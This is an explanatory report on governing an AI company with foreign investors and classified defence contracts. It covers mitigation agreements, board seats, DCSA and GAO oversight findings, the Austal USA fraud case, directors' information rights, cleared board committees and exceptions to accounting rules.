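A company with a limited clearance does not need the outside directors or the security committee, but the clearance is a poor basis for a defence business because each new contract requires a separate one. A company owned or controlled by a foreign government also cannot use a limited clearance to get access to proscribed information.

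### The example company's board at each stage

Suppose the example company keeps its nine seats throughout and always respects the safety trust's right to choose three directors. Assume also that the foreign company has bought out the sovereign fund by the third stage. The arrangements below are inferred from the rules, and DCSA could ask for something stricter.

| Foreign stake and arrangement | Inside directors | Outside directors or proxy holders | Officer directors | Trust's directors | Other non-executives |
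|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6%, board resolution if DCSA requires one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 20% and one seat, security control agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 55%, special security agreement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 55%, proxy agreement | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The board's membership does not change at the first stage. If DCSA wants a resolution, the directors certify that the sovereign fund will not have access to classified information.

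At the second stage, the fund names one director and the company finds one outside director. They replace two non-executives. The company can still compete for Top Secret work unless the Secretary decides that the fund effectively controls it.

The third stage is harder. Under a special security agreement, one inside director, three outside directors, two executives and the trust's three directors fill all nine seats, so the old chair, one of the other non-executives, has to leave. A cleared director must take over as chair. If the foreign company insists on two inside directors, the board needs a tenth seat.

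DCSA could go further and require outside directors to be a majority of the board. With six other directors, the board would need at least seven outside directors, for a total of at least 13. The trust's share of the seats would fall from a third to less than a quarter.

A proxy agreement leaves room for one more non-executive director, but it puts the trust's position at greater risk. The template lets proxy holders appoint and remove the other directors "in their sole discretion", and it overrides any inconsistent bylaw. That clause is written for a company whose shares all belong to a single foreign owner. Here, other investors hold 45% of the votes, and the trust has its own right to choose three directors. The company would have to ask DCSA to write the trust's right into the agreement. It should also put that right in its charter and require the trust's consent to any change.

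### Who else loses sight of the work

Excluding a foreign owner and excluding the company's own directors have separate causes. The example company excluded six of its nine directors from classified information before any foreign investor arrived, because their duties did not require access. Those exclusions remain in place under a mitigation agreement and would remain even if the foreign owner sold all its shares.

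The agreement can make their position worse, because the government security committee normally excludes ordinary non-executive directors, even those with a clearance. Unless DCSA approves something else, its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and the cleared officer directors. In the example company, the trust's director who already holds a Secret clearance would be left off the committee at the second and third stages. The rule allows exceptions, so the company could ask DCSA to admit her.

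The balance of votes changes too. At the third stage, the three outside directors or proxy holders and the two executives all have clearances. Those five make a quorum under Delaware's default rules, so they could approve a classified contract without any of the trust's directors present, unless the agreement or bylaws require a different quorum.

Oversight improves in another respect. Before the foreign investment, the board had excluded every non-executive except the chair from classified information. At the third stage, at least three non-executives are not excluded, and the new ones had no connection with the company before they were appointed. They may ask harder questions than a chair who has known the chief executive for years.

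The proxy holders' priorities may differ from the trust's, however. The proxy template requires them to act first in the US national interest and then, where the two do not conflict, in the interests of the company and its shareholders. It does not mention a public benefit or a safety mission. If a military use broke one of the company's safety promises but the proxy holders thought it served the national interest, the template would favour going ahead.

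The company might try to protect its main board by putting the classified work into a subsidiary and applying the proxy agreement only there. The nine directors would keep their seats, but under the template, every business the foreign owner controls counts as an affiliate, except the cleared company and the businesses it controls. With a 55% foreign owner, the example company would be an affiliate of its own subsidiary. Its engineers and its trust's directors would need a proxy holder's approval to visit the subsidiary, just as the foreign owner's staff would, even if they were all US citizens.

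## Running the arrangement and spotting its failures

A mitigation agreement limits what a foreign owner may decide and know, but the owner's staff will still want to visit, send emails and share computers. The government security committee, which meets every quarter, and the facility security officer, who deals with security every day, are mainly responsible for policing this contact.

### The committee, the security officer and the plans

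DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, a web page that predates the current rule, lists the duties of outside directors, proxy holders and voting trustees. They attend the quarterly meetings of the full board and the committee. The committee makes sure the company has procedures to protect classified and export-controlled information, and that someone promptly investigates and reports any violation. It must also stop the company from harming its classified contracts, a duty that can draw the committee into business decisions. For example, if managers wanted to retire a model that a classified project still used, the committee would have grounds to object.

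The full board also needs at least some of these directors present for a quorum, according to *FOCI Mitigation* (2024), a podcast from the law firm Holland & Knight. At the third stage of foreign investment in the example company, six directors could attend, one more than Delaware law requires, and still be unable to vote if all three outside directors were absent.

The firm keeps a list of candidates for these posts, typically former government officials and retired senior officers. They understand secrecy, but an AI company may have to look harder for someone who can also tell whether a model is working properly.

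The security officer is the committee's principal adviser. She helps it write the company's security plans, checks that employees follow them and makes sure DCSA hears of any attempt to break the agreement. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) describes five plans. The last column of the table gives examples of how each plan might apply to an AI company.

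| Plan | What it controls | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Technology control plan | Classified and export-controlled information | Who may open restricted code |
| Electronic communications plan | Email, calls and networks | A chat system shared with the parent |
| Affiliated operations plan | Services that the company and its affiliates provide to each other | Computing power rented from the parent |
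| Visitation plan | Visits by affiliates and foreign nationals | The parent's engineers coming to test a model |
| Facilities location plan | Premises close to an affiliate's | Two laboratories in one building |

The affiliated operations plan could cause an AI company the most trouble. The government's template prohibits most dealings between affiliates or requires advance approval for them. A company can quickly sign something close to the template and ask for exceptions later, or spend time negotiating the exceptions first. Brower and Capito, lawyers in this field, think negotiating first is almost always better. A company that trains its models on its parent's computers would be unwise to start with a plan that might require fresh approval for each new use.

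Suppose the example company has a special security agreement, and its foreign parent's safety researchers want to spend a week with its testing team. The security officer checks the visit against the visitation plan and gets the necessary approval. She follows the technology control plan to keep the visitors away from classified logs and restricted code. Afterwards the team writes down what it discussed, and the communications plan covers any follow-up calls. The two groups can still work together on unclassified safety research, but a busy team might decide against it because of the paperwork.

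The company sends DCSA a compliance report once a year. As GAO described the process in 2005, the report can cover breaches of the agreement, changes to the company's structure or security procedures, and other problems. DCSA's local representative then meets the people responsible for compliance. DCSA also carries out a security review, which its guidance at that time required every 12 months for companies under these agreements.

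### Who hears about a problem

An employee who notices a breach tells the security officer, who informs the committee and DCSA. Under DCSA's list of duties, outside directors and proxy holders must report attempted violations and important changes to DCSA's representative. The list includes no similar duty to tell the rest of the board or the shareholders.

| Who reports | To whom | What about |
|---|---|---|
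| Employees | Security officer | Visits, contacts and suspected breaches |
| Security officer | Committee and DCSA | Whether the plans are working, and attempts to break the agreement |
| Committee | DCSA | Violations, material changes and the annual report |
| Outside directors | Foreign parent, as a courtesy | A general briefing without classified information |

The last line in the table is only good practice. Holland & Knight's Antonia Tzinova said that some outside directors invite the parent to a short briefing after each board or committee meeting, because the parent otherwise has "very little visibility" into how the company is run. Directors outside the committee could ask for the same briefing. A company would do well to agree on these briefings before anything goes wrong, since an outside director worried about a breach will be inclined to say less.

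### How many companies, and how many inspectors

No recent public count shows how many companies use each instrument. Tzinova, a practising lawyer, estimated in October 2024 that about 170 to 176 companies were under security control, special security or proxy agreements. The official figures are much older.

| Date | Security control agreements | Special security agreements | Proxy agreements | Voting trusts | Total |
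|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August 1994 | Not counted | 33 | 15 | 6 | 54 |
| 2011 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| October 2024 | No split | No split | No split | No split | About 170–176 |

The 1994 figures come from GAO. Those for 2011, from the Department of Defense, may cover only new agreements.

DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, 329 of them in the field, according to GAO's 2026 report. The total was 19 percent higher than a year earlier. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about 38 for each field employee, but the field staff include computer specialists and managers, so an individual inspector may well have more. The work is also unevenly spread, with about 45 percent of the facilities under FOCI in the Mid-Atlantic region.

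DCSA's guidance for 2024 listed foreign-influenced facilities that go more than 18 months without a review as a key risk. Its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many security weaknesses for every year a review is late. The companies reviewed late may have had weaker security to begin with, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

### How foreign owners got around the agreements

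The most detailed evidence dates from 1992 to 1995, when GAO examined 14 foreign-owned contractors. Thirteen were under special security agreements, proxy agreements or a voting trust, and one had an arrangement of its own. The auditors read board minutes, visitor logs and telephone bills, and interviewed managers and directors. They chose the companies partly because their work was sensitive, so the results cannot be generalized to all 54 companies then under such agreements. GAO did not try to find out whether any foreign owner had obtained classified information.

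The auditors found extensive contact between some companies and their foreign owners. One company under a special security agreement received 236 visits from its owner's representatives in a year, lasting about seven days each, which works out to four or five visitors on an average day. Another company made more than 550 calls to its owner's country in a month. Much of this contact was legitimate business, and other companies had far less. But the reports employees wrote afterwards usually named only the people and the programme, so nobody could check what they had discussed.

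At one company, a foreign national employed by the parent helped with a computer system for the B-2 bomber and could see export-controlled information, although the company had not obtained the required licence. This broke export rules, though the information was not necessarily classified.

Owners also had more influence than their agreements allowed. One parent regularly reviewed the strategic plan and budget of a company under a proxy agreement, and at least once rejected the plan because it wanted more collaboration with its own business. Another company under a proxy agreement owed its parent more than the company was worth, which gave the parent leverage even without a vote on the board. One of the company's proxy holders thought it would probably have gone out of business without the loans.

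The outside directors, proxy holders and voting trustees who were supposed to prevent this were actively involved in both management and security at only two of the 14 companies. They earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. Most let the security officer approve visits by engineers, but the officer often did not know enough about the technology to judge what the visitors should hear. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some of the directors flatly refused, saying that they had held important positions and did not consider such detailed work their role.

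Some also had reasons to please the company. One proxy holder was also its part-time chief executive and earned about $272,000 a year for the two jobs, compared with $50,000 for serving only as a proxy holder. He had concealed an earlier business connection with the foreign owner. When government investigators looked into possible violations at the company, the proxy holders refused to let them interview employees without company supervision, citing their duty to the company. The Pentagon ruled that the refusal broke the security agreement, but the part-time chief executive remained a proxy holder.

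Security officers were vulnerable too. At one company, the president overruled an officer who wanted a new security procedure. The officer went to the outside directors, who imposed the procedure and let the managers think the directors had come up with it. GAO said that a less confident officer might not have asked for help.

GAO recommended that outside directors and proxy holders approve visits themselves, interview a sample of the employees who had met the owner's staff, and control the security officer's pay and employment. The Pentagon agreed with the general aim but preferred education and encouragement over new requirements. GAO answered that it had seen such encouragement fail.

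Inspectors received their first guidelines on foreign ownership in September 1994. Until then, they had inspected these companies much as they inspected any other. The rule now also requires outside directors to be disinterested when first appointed. At the time of GAO's review, that standard expressly covered only proxy holders and voting trustees.

### What later audits found

In 2005 GAO reviewed the agency that supervised these companies, then named the Defense Security Service. GAO examined 27 case files and found companies that had reported foreign ties very late or not at all. One hired a foreign national as its president, and the agency learned of this nine months later from the company's website. Another had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before GAO's auditors noticed. A third appeared to have operated with access to classified information, and without protective measures,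 for at least six months after a foreign takeover.

The agency could not say how many companies were under all the types of mitigation. Two of its representatives admitted that they had not held the required annual meetings with companies under a proxy agreement and a security control agreement. The files do not show how common such lapses were nationwide, and the agency could not tell either, because it did not collect the results of its annual meetings in one place.

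The Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and accepted the other only in part, but it later did some of what GAO had asked. GAO's record of the recommendations shows that by 2015 the agency had clarified when and how companies should report foreign deals, and it later set up a group of specialists at headquarters. But the record shows no system for measuring how long companies operate before protection is in place, or for combining the results of annual meetings and compliance reports. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the agreements work in general.

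GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) examined another sample too small to generalise from, 13 facilities that all had mitigation agreements. GAO concluded that the agency had become better at identifying foreign influence but had been unable to review about 60 percent of all cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. The agency scheduled facilities with mitigation agreements among the first, so a smaller share of them may have gone unreviewed. It planned to concentrate on the technologies that foreign adversaries most wanted.

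A later audit by the Pentagon's inspector general assessed the strength of mitigation at cleared companies. Inside Defense reported one finding, that existing policies did not clearly divide responsibility for national interest determinations. That could explain delays in approving access to proscribed information, but it is little help in judging whether foreign owners get around their agreements.

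Together, the audits are much better evidence of poor checking than of leaked secrets. In 2026 GAO reported 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, but that figure covers all cleared contractors, and most reports came from the contractors themselves. A company that looks harder for violations may report more.

### Austal USA and the owner who was misled

In the opposite failure, a separated subsidiary misleads its owner. Austal USA builds warships for the US Navy in Alabama and belongs to Austal Limited, a listed Australian shipbuilder. In August 2024, Austal USA agreed to plead guilty to securities fraud and obstructing a federal audit. The company admitted the facts below in the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024). Prosecutors charged three former executives separately, and the company's plea does not establish their guilt.

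Austal USA calculated its profit on each ship from an estimate of what the finished ship would cost. In late 2012 and early 2013, the manager who estimated the cost of materials found millions of dollars in extra costs on every Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, and reported this to senior colleagues. The company offset the increase with an entry called a "program challenge", which it presented as a savings target, instead of recording the increase in full.

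Suppose a ship sells for $400 million and will really cost $395 million, leaving a profit of $5 million. If the company enters a "challenge" of $20 million, the estimated cost falls to $375 million and the estimated profit rises to $25 million, even though nobody has saved any money.

The false figures went into a monthly report to Austal USA's board, which included some of the parent's executives. The parent also received the accounts and used them in its own published results. In July 2016, after a review of the ship programme, the parent announced a write-back of $115 million. The fraud had inflated the value of its securities by more than $48 million.

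Austal USA agreed to a $24 million penalty. WorkBoat reported that the appropriate penalty under the sentencing guidelines was $73.57 million, but the Justice Department found that the company could not afford it. In a parallel case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company agreed to compensate investors through a claims process that the commission runs.

The mitigation agreement may have kept the parent from seeing the fraud. It was probably a special security agreement, since the parent's executives had seats on the subsidiary's board and a standard proxy agreement has no inside directors. According to the plea agreement, the mitigation requirements limited the parent's ability to "influence or control the operations of Austal USA". An owner without such limits could have sent its own cost engineers to the shipyard, where they might have met the manager who had found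 the extra costs. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way the agreement could have mattered.

There is stronger evidence that the company's ordinary financial controls were weak. The parent received false financial reports every month. The executives behind them also deceived people whom the mitigation agreement did not keep out, including the company's outside accountants. When the Navy asked federal auditors to check the company's finances, they too received false figures, and the finance chief refused to let them meet the accountants. The Justice Department called the company's financial controls inadequate and ineffective. The company's later improvements included audit and compliance committees of the board.

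The mitigation requirements also applied during the review that led to the 2016 write-back, so they did not make the extra costs impossible to find. At most, the agreement removed some of the parent's chances to find those costs earlier.

The parent blamed individuals and controls. John Rothwell, a director and former chairman, said that the employees responsible had left and that Austal had "made numerous governance changes", according to Breaking Defense (2024). ABC News' *Military shipbuilder Austal says investigation settlement in best interest of company* reports that executives pointed to new financial controls. A company settling a fraud case has an interest in presenting the problem as solved. Prosecutors said in the plea agreement that the reforms were unfinished, and they required an independent monitor for three years.

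The monitor must give its reports to the boards of both companies. Austal USA's compliance officials may also report directly to a committee of the parent's board. A foreign owner can therefore get an independent account of a cleared subsidiary's controls without running the subsidiary or seeing classified information. Austal got this only after a criminal case, but another owner could ask for something similar when negotiating its agreement.

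An AI company could have the same problem with safety figures. Suppose the example company's executives send the board a monthly count of serious model failures on classified systems, but have narrowed the definition of "serious" without saying so. The safety trust's directors would see a reassuring number and have no easy way to question the engineers. An independent tester with the right clearances could check the definition and the count.

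Austal is a single case, so it shows that an owner can be misled this way but not how often it happens. Brower and Capito describe the wider problem without naming companies. They write that under a special security agreement, the owner cannot direct most of what the company does, and the owner's investment suffers if the outside directors run the board badly.

### Removing an outside director

According to Holland & Knight, an owner can remove an outside director only for a good reason, such as a breach of duty, and with DCSA's approval. In rare cases, when a director's actions threaten serious harm to the business, the owner can remove the director at once and notify DCSA immediately.

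Brower, who used to work for DCSA's predecessor, and Capito also warn that an owner that wants to remove a director must usually notify the government first, and that a director who objects may complain that the owner is trying to gain improper control. Even if the complaint is baseless, the owner then has to defend itself before the agency on which the company's clearance depends. Many owners will presumably keep a mediocre director instead.

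The complaint might also be true. In GAO's 1996 review, a foreign owner dismissed two successive presidents of a US company. The first said he was dismissed for trying to enforce the special security agreement. The owner blamed poor business results both times, and the outside directors agreed. The agreements GAO examined let owners replace any director for any reason, though the Pentagon was by then adding a requirement for government approval. That requirement protects idle directors as well as those who stand up to the owner.

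The best time to deal with this is before the appointment. The owner can set out in writing how often it expects directors to visit, what they will review and which failures would justify removal. It should also settle their pay in advance, since Holland & Knight warns that an owner could otherwise use pay to influence them. If the owner later wants to remove a director, a record of missed meetings or ignored audit findings will persuade DCSA more easily than a general complaint about performance.

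The restrictions can remain after foreign ownership ends. Even if a US buyer takes over the company, removing the outside directors or proxy holders requires DCSA's approval, which Tzinova said can take close to a year.

### Warning signs

A director, owner or employee who sees several of these signs should ask for an independent check:

- Outside directors or proxy holders attend four meetings a year and never talk to engineers on their own.
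- Records of contact with the owner's staff give names and project titles but not what people discussed.
- Managers can overrule the security officer or decide her pay without the committee's agreement.
- An outside director or proxy holder also earns money from the company as an executive or consultant.
- The company depends on its owner's loans or computers, or waits for the owner's approval before adopting a budget.
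- Reported costs or safety failures stay flat while the people doing the work describe growing problems.
- Managers keep outside auditors and government auditors from speaking to each other.
- More than a year has passed since the last annual meeting with DCSA.

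## What excluded directors and shareholders can still learn and do

When a board excludes some of its members from classified information, they keep their votes and their share of responsibility for the company. Delaware law gives every director a broad right to see company records and requires them to watch for serious risks. But federal law, which prevails where the two conflict, forbids anyone to give classified information to unauthorised people, and doing so can be a crime. An excluded director therefore has to supervise the classified work indirectly, through the company's money, staff and policies and through the executives who run that work.

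### A director's right to company records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware judges have called this access "essentially unfettered".

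In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery described three limits on a director's access to the company's legal advice. The company may withhold the advice if the director agreed to this in advance, if the board openly formed a committee with its own lawyers, or if the director and the company have become such clear opponents that they can no longer share a lawyer.

A company could borrow the court's reasoning, although the court was not considering state secrets. A committee of cleared directors resembles the openly formed committee, because every director knows that it exists and that its members hear things the others don't. A company could also argue that a director who voted for her own exclusion agreed to it in advance.

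### The duty to monitor

The duty to monitor comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings important information, including reports of lawbreaking, to the board.

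The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. They are not liable merely because the system fails. The directors in that case won because their bank had a reasonable compliance programme, even though the bank had paid $50 million in penalties for not reporting suspicious transactions.

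For years shareholders nearly always lost lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no schedule for managers to report to it on the subject. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, after two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had a committee for classified programmes at the time but none responsible for aircraft safety.

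These decisions make it risky for a board to leave reports about its most important safety problems to managers' discretion. They are less helpful to a director who wants to enforce an AI company's own promises. The duty mainly concerns breaches of the law, and the Court of Chancery refused to extend it to ordinary business risk in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses. The duty would clearly apply if the company helped a classified customer use a model for illegal surveillance, but probably not if the company quietly relaxed a voluntary limit on lawful military use, unless a statute or contract made that limit binding.

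Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees. An excluded director can therefore rely on a cleared committee's report that a secret programme is sound, as long as nothing suggests that the committee is wrong or has not examined the programme.

Because liability requires bad faith, a court is unlikely to hold an excluded director liable for failing to read documents that federal law kept from her. The board as a whole has a weaker excuse if it arranged for no one to supervise the classified work. Both conclusions are inferences from cases that did not involve classified information.

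### When a director demands a secret document

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a director's demand for classified records, and legal scholars have written far more about government reviews of foreign investment than about American directors shut out of their own company's work. The likely outcome of such a demand is still fairly clear.

The Supreme Court's main decision on security clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A labourer at a submarine base had lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, and the Court held that an employment appeals board could not second-guess the denial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) quotes the Court's explanation that judges have "been reluctant to intrude upon the authority of the Executive" in national security unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress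 has passed no law giving company directors access to classified information.

A Delaware judge would probably use section 220(d) to attach conditions to an inspection. For example, the judge could order the company to hand over a contract's unclassified price and termination clauses but not its classified annex. The Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs the handling of classified information in federal criminal cases, does not apply to a boardroom dispute in Delaware.

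A cleared director who told an excluded one what happened in a classified session would break a non-disclosure agreement with the government, whatever Delaware law required of either as a director. Anyone with access to classified information has to sign this agreement, the SF 312, which a government briefing booklet republished by The Black Vault describes as contractual.

### What exclusion leaves in place

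An excluded director can still learn a good deal about a secret contract. The table shows what is usually available, but each case depends on the contracting agency's classification guidance, and on some programmes even the customer's name is secret.

| Subject | What an excluded director can usually learn | What may be classified |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Price, length and termination terms | What the customer uses the model for |
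| Model | Which commercial version the company started from | Changes made for the customer, and failures on classified tasks |
| Usage limits | The company's written policy | An exception for a classified operation |
| Staff | How many people work on the project, and who leads them | What those people learn |
| Money | Revenue, costs and profit | Why costs rose |

Exclusion doesn't affect the board's ordinary powers either. Excluded directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive, cut a budget or refuse to renew a contract. They can also adopt a company-wide policy, such as a rule that no customer receives a model before the safety team has tested it. In the example company, the six excluded directors could do any of these things without the cleared directors' support.

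It is hard to know when to use those powers. Suppose the example company budgets $10 million a year for computing costs on its classified contract but spends $30 million. The excluded directors can see the overrun and ask about it. The chief executive may answer that the customer changed its requirements and that he can't say more. That answer could be honest, but it could also conceal a decision the directors would have opposed.

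### What exclusion takes away

Suppose the example company's published policy prohibits using its models to select targets unless a person approves each one. An agency that runs a model on a Secret network asks for an exception for one operation and gives its reasons in a classified letter. The chief executive agrees, and engineers retrain the model to stop refusing such requests.

The excluded directors might see only a contract amendment for "additional model adaptation" and $3 million in extra revenue. They might never learn that the company had waived its policy or now had a version of the model without the usual refusals. If the engineers concluded that the retrained model was unreliable, that finding could be classified too.

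The fact that the company granted an exception might be unclassified, even if the operation and the reasons were Secret. An excluded director who hears "that's classified" should ask which part is classified, and ask the company to put the same question to the contracting agency.

Directors could also ask the chief executive every quarter whether all classified work complies with company policy. A change from "yes" to "I can't answer" would suggest that some of it no longer does. But a security officer could object that the chief executive was revealing a classified fact by not answering, and might tell him to decline every time. Directors who want a regular answer need the agency to agree to the question before anything goes wrong.

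### How defence contractors use cleared committees

Large defence contractors deal with this problem by assigning classified matters to a board committee whose members have clearances. Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law lets a committee use most of the board's powers, though it cannot amend the bylaws or approve a merger.

Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) has the most demanding membership rules of the four charters compared below. The committee must have at least three cleared directors, all independent under the stock exchange's rules, and one must also sit on the audit committee. Executives cannot be members. The chair, Heather Wilson, is a former Secretary of the Air Force, according to *Heather Wilson*, a profile on the investor data site Fintool.

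The *Special Activities Committee Charter* (2025) of RTX, which makes Patriot missiles and Pratt & Whitney engines, requires members to obtain whatever clearances the government demands for the committee's work, so a director can join first and get cleared afterwards. Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) lets the committee operate with fewer than three members when too few directors are cleared. *Classified Business Oversight Committee*, the charter used by Cubic, a smaller defence and transport technology company, allows up to a third of the members to be executives.

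| Company | Members | Meetings | What the rest of the board hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | At least three cleared independent directors | At least two a year | Every committee action, as far as its classification allows |
| RTX | Directors who obtain the necessary clearances | As required | Reports and recommendations "as appropriate" |
| Boeing | Normally three or more cleared directors, at least two of them independent | As often as the committee thinks necessary | Recommendations that do not reveal classified information |
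| Cubic | At least two-thirds directors, with an independent chair | As often as the committee thinks necessary | Regular reports from the chair |

All four committees review the strategy, finances or risks of classified programmes. Lockheed's committee also reviews the security of the company's staff, data and facilities, and must assess how AI and other new technologies affect classified programmes. RTX's committee looks at classified projects and possible acquisitions that carry special financial or reputational risks, and it can hire its own advisers if they meet the security requirements.

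They also meet less often than other committees. Boeing's special programmes committee met three times in 2024, while its audit committee met 13 times and its aerospace safety committee 12 times (Fintool's *Lynne Doughtie*). RTX's special activities committee met four times that year and its audit committee eight times (Fintool's *Ellen Pawlikowski*). A few long meetings can cover a lot, so these counts are only a rough guide to how closely members supervise the work.

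RTX has an arrangement that would suit an AI company. Under the *Governance and Public Policy Committee Charter*, RTX's governance committee oversees product safety for the whole company, monitors its development of AI, and must liaise with the special activities committee on the safety of classified products. Fintool's *James Winnefeld Jr* lists Winnefeld as chair of the special activities committee and a member of the governance committee. A director who knows the classified facts therefore takes part in setting the company's general safety policy and can notice if the policy diverges from those facts. He still can't tell his uncleared colleagues everything he knows.

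### Whether a cleared committee is enough

The case for these committees is that no director checks everything, and boards already rely on an audit committee to examine the accounts. The full board can choose the members of a classified committee, and at Lockheed and Boeing the charters let it remove them at any time. At Lockheed, at least, every member is independent of management. A former Secretary of the Air Force is also better placed to question a secret aircraft programme than most of her colleagues would be, even if they had full access.

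The comparison with an audit committee is flawed, however, because any director can ask to see the evidence behind an audit committee's report that the accounts are sound, while an excluded director cannot ask to see the evidence on a classified programme. Lockheed's charter, for example, lets the board revise most actions of the committee overseeing classified programmes, but limits that committee's reports according to their classification. The board could therefore have the power to reverse a decision without being allowed to know that the committee had made it.

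Some programmes are closed even to the committee. According to Lockheed's charter, certain work has special access requirements and is open to few people. The company will request access when the committee needs it, but members need not maintain continuous access to every programme. Cubic's charter includes a similar warning about compartmented work. For the most sensitive projects, the board may therefore depend on a committee that relies on managers to tell it when to request access.

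Lockheed Martin (2024) told investors that senior leaders brief the committee "as appropriate" on the cybersecurity of classified programmes, while the full board oversees the rest of the company's cybersecurity. After *Marchand*, an AI company would be wise to set a fixed schedule for these briefings in the charter rather than leave the timing to managers.

Financial results are one of the few ways outsiders can check how such programmes are going, but a poor one. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Lockheed lost $1.7 billion on classified programmes (Lockheed Martin, 2026). After tax, the losses reduced its earnings from $7.67 a share to $2.22, or by about 70 percent. Lockheed already had its cleared committee by then, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee missed the problem or gave early warnings that managers ignored. The losses alone do not show that it was careless, since contractors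 also lose money on unclassified programmes.

A well-run committee is probably adequate for a company whose directors mainly worry about cost, security and legal compliance. It is less satisfactory for an AI company that has publicly promised to limit how people use its models. Someone has to check whether classified work keeps that promise, and a committee of retired officials chosen for their defence experience may never raise the question. None of the four charters mentions limits on what customers may do with the company's products, so an AI company would need to write that check into its committee's charter.

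The example company could not copy Lockheed's charter as it stands, because its cleared directors are the chief executive, the president and the chair, and only the chair can count as independent. Under Cubic's rules, the three could form a committee immediately, but the two executives could outvote the chair on how to supervise their own work. To meet Lockheed's standard, the company would need clearances for two more independent directors.

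Appointing two directors to a committee that reviews classified programmes would give them duties that require access, at least on paper, which would make it easier to justify their clearances to DCSA. This is an inference from DCSA's general practice, and the agency could still object. The government has long worked with contractors that have such committees, which should help the case.

### What shareholders can get

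Shareholders have weaker rights to information than directors. A shareholder who wants to inspect a Delaware company's records must show a proper purpose, and amendments in March 2025 mostly confined inspections to formal documents, including board and committee minutes and the materials that directors received. If a classified committee's minutes are themselves classified, the shareholder cannot have them.

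A shareholder can still vote against directors, sell the shares or sue on the company's behalf. If the lawsuit concerns secret work, however, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) involved a dispute between two contractors and the Pentagon over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court concluded that judges could not decide the contractors' main defence without exposing secrets, and it left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. Shareholders who accused directors of mismanaging a classified AI project might also find that no court could decide their claim.

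### The national-security exception for company accounts

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail and to maintain adequate internal accounting controls. Congress added these duties in 1977, after investigators found that American companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials in false accounts. The 1977 law also created a national security exception, in section 13(b)(3).

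A company can use the exception only if the head of a federal department or agency responsible for national security issues a specific written directive, under authority from the President, that sets out the facts and circumstances it covers. A person who cooperates with the agency head under that directive is free of the duties in section 13(b)(2) for those acts. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. In May 2006 President George W. Bush assigned his role in authorising these directives to the Director of National Intelligence.

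The explanation attached to an early draft, the SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), warned that without an exception, a company might break the law by failing to disclose secret work fully in its books or to its accountants, or by making entries that disguised the work.

The draft would have applied only where accurate books were likely to reveal classified information. It would also have required the President to review the directives every year and certify that they complied with the law. The enacted exception has neither condition. Instead, agency heads must send a yearly summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The law doesn't require anyone to tell shareholders whether a company has received a directive, so they cannot find out.

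Suppose an intelligence agency wants the example company, once listed, to record a purchase of computer chips under a misleading description. If the chief executive agrees at an official's informal request, the company has probably broken the law on accurate books. The company is protected for that entry if the agency head signs a valid directive first. On the wording of section 13(b)(3), a directive lifts only the duties in paragraph (2). It would not excuse executives who told investors that a loss-making contract was profitable, because the ban on securities fraud comes from other provisions.

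An excluded director on the audit committee may have to approve accounts that contain a deliberately vague entry, without knowing that a directive exists. She can ask the company's lawyers to confirm that every departure from normal bookkeeping has a legal basis, and they might be able to do so without describing that basis.

### What auditors can check

An outside auditor gives an opinion on all of a company's accounts, including its classified contracts. If those contracts are large enough to matter, the audit firm needs people with the right clearances and a need-to-know, or it must find other evidence for the figures. Cubic's charter assigns the audit of its classified business to its outside accounting firm, not to the committee. At Lockheed, the committee can review classified work with the internal auditors and the outside firm.

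Securities law requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify the company's financial reports personally. If the board has excluded the finance chief, that officer would have to rely on cleared accountants for the figures on secret contracts, much as an excluded director relies on a committee.

The government's own auditors, at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, include staff for classified work. They check whether the Pentagon is paying a fair price and do not work for the company's shareholders.

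Auditors examine a company's finances, so even an auditor with full access has no reason to ask whether an AI company waived a usage limit, unless the waiver affected revenue or created a legal liability. Full access also doesn't guarantee accurate figures, as shown by the false cost estimates at Austal USA, the foreign-owned shipbuilder. An AI company's board should not treat a clean audit of a classified contract as evidence that the model is safe or that its use complies with company policy.

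### Leaving classified facts out of public filings

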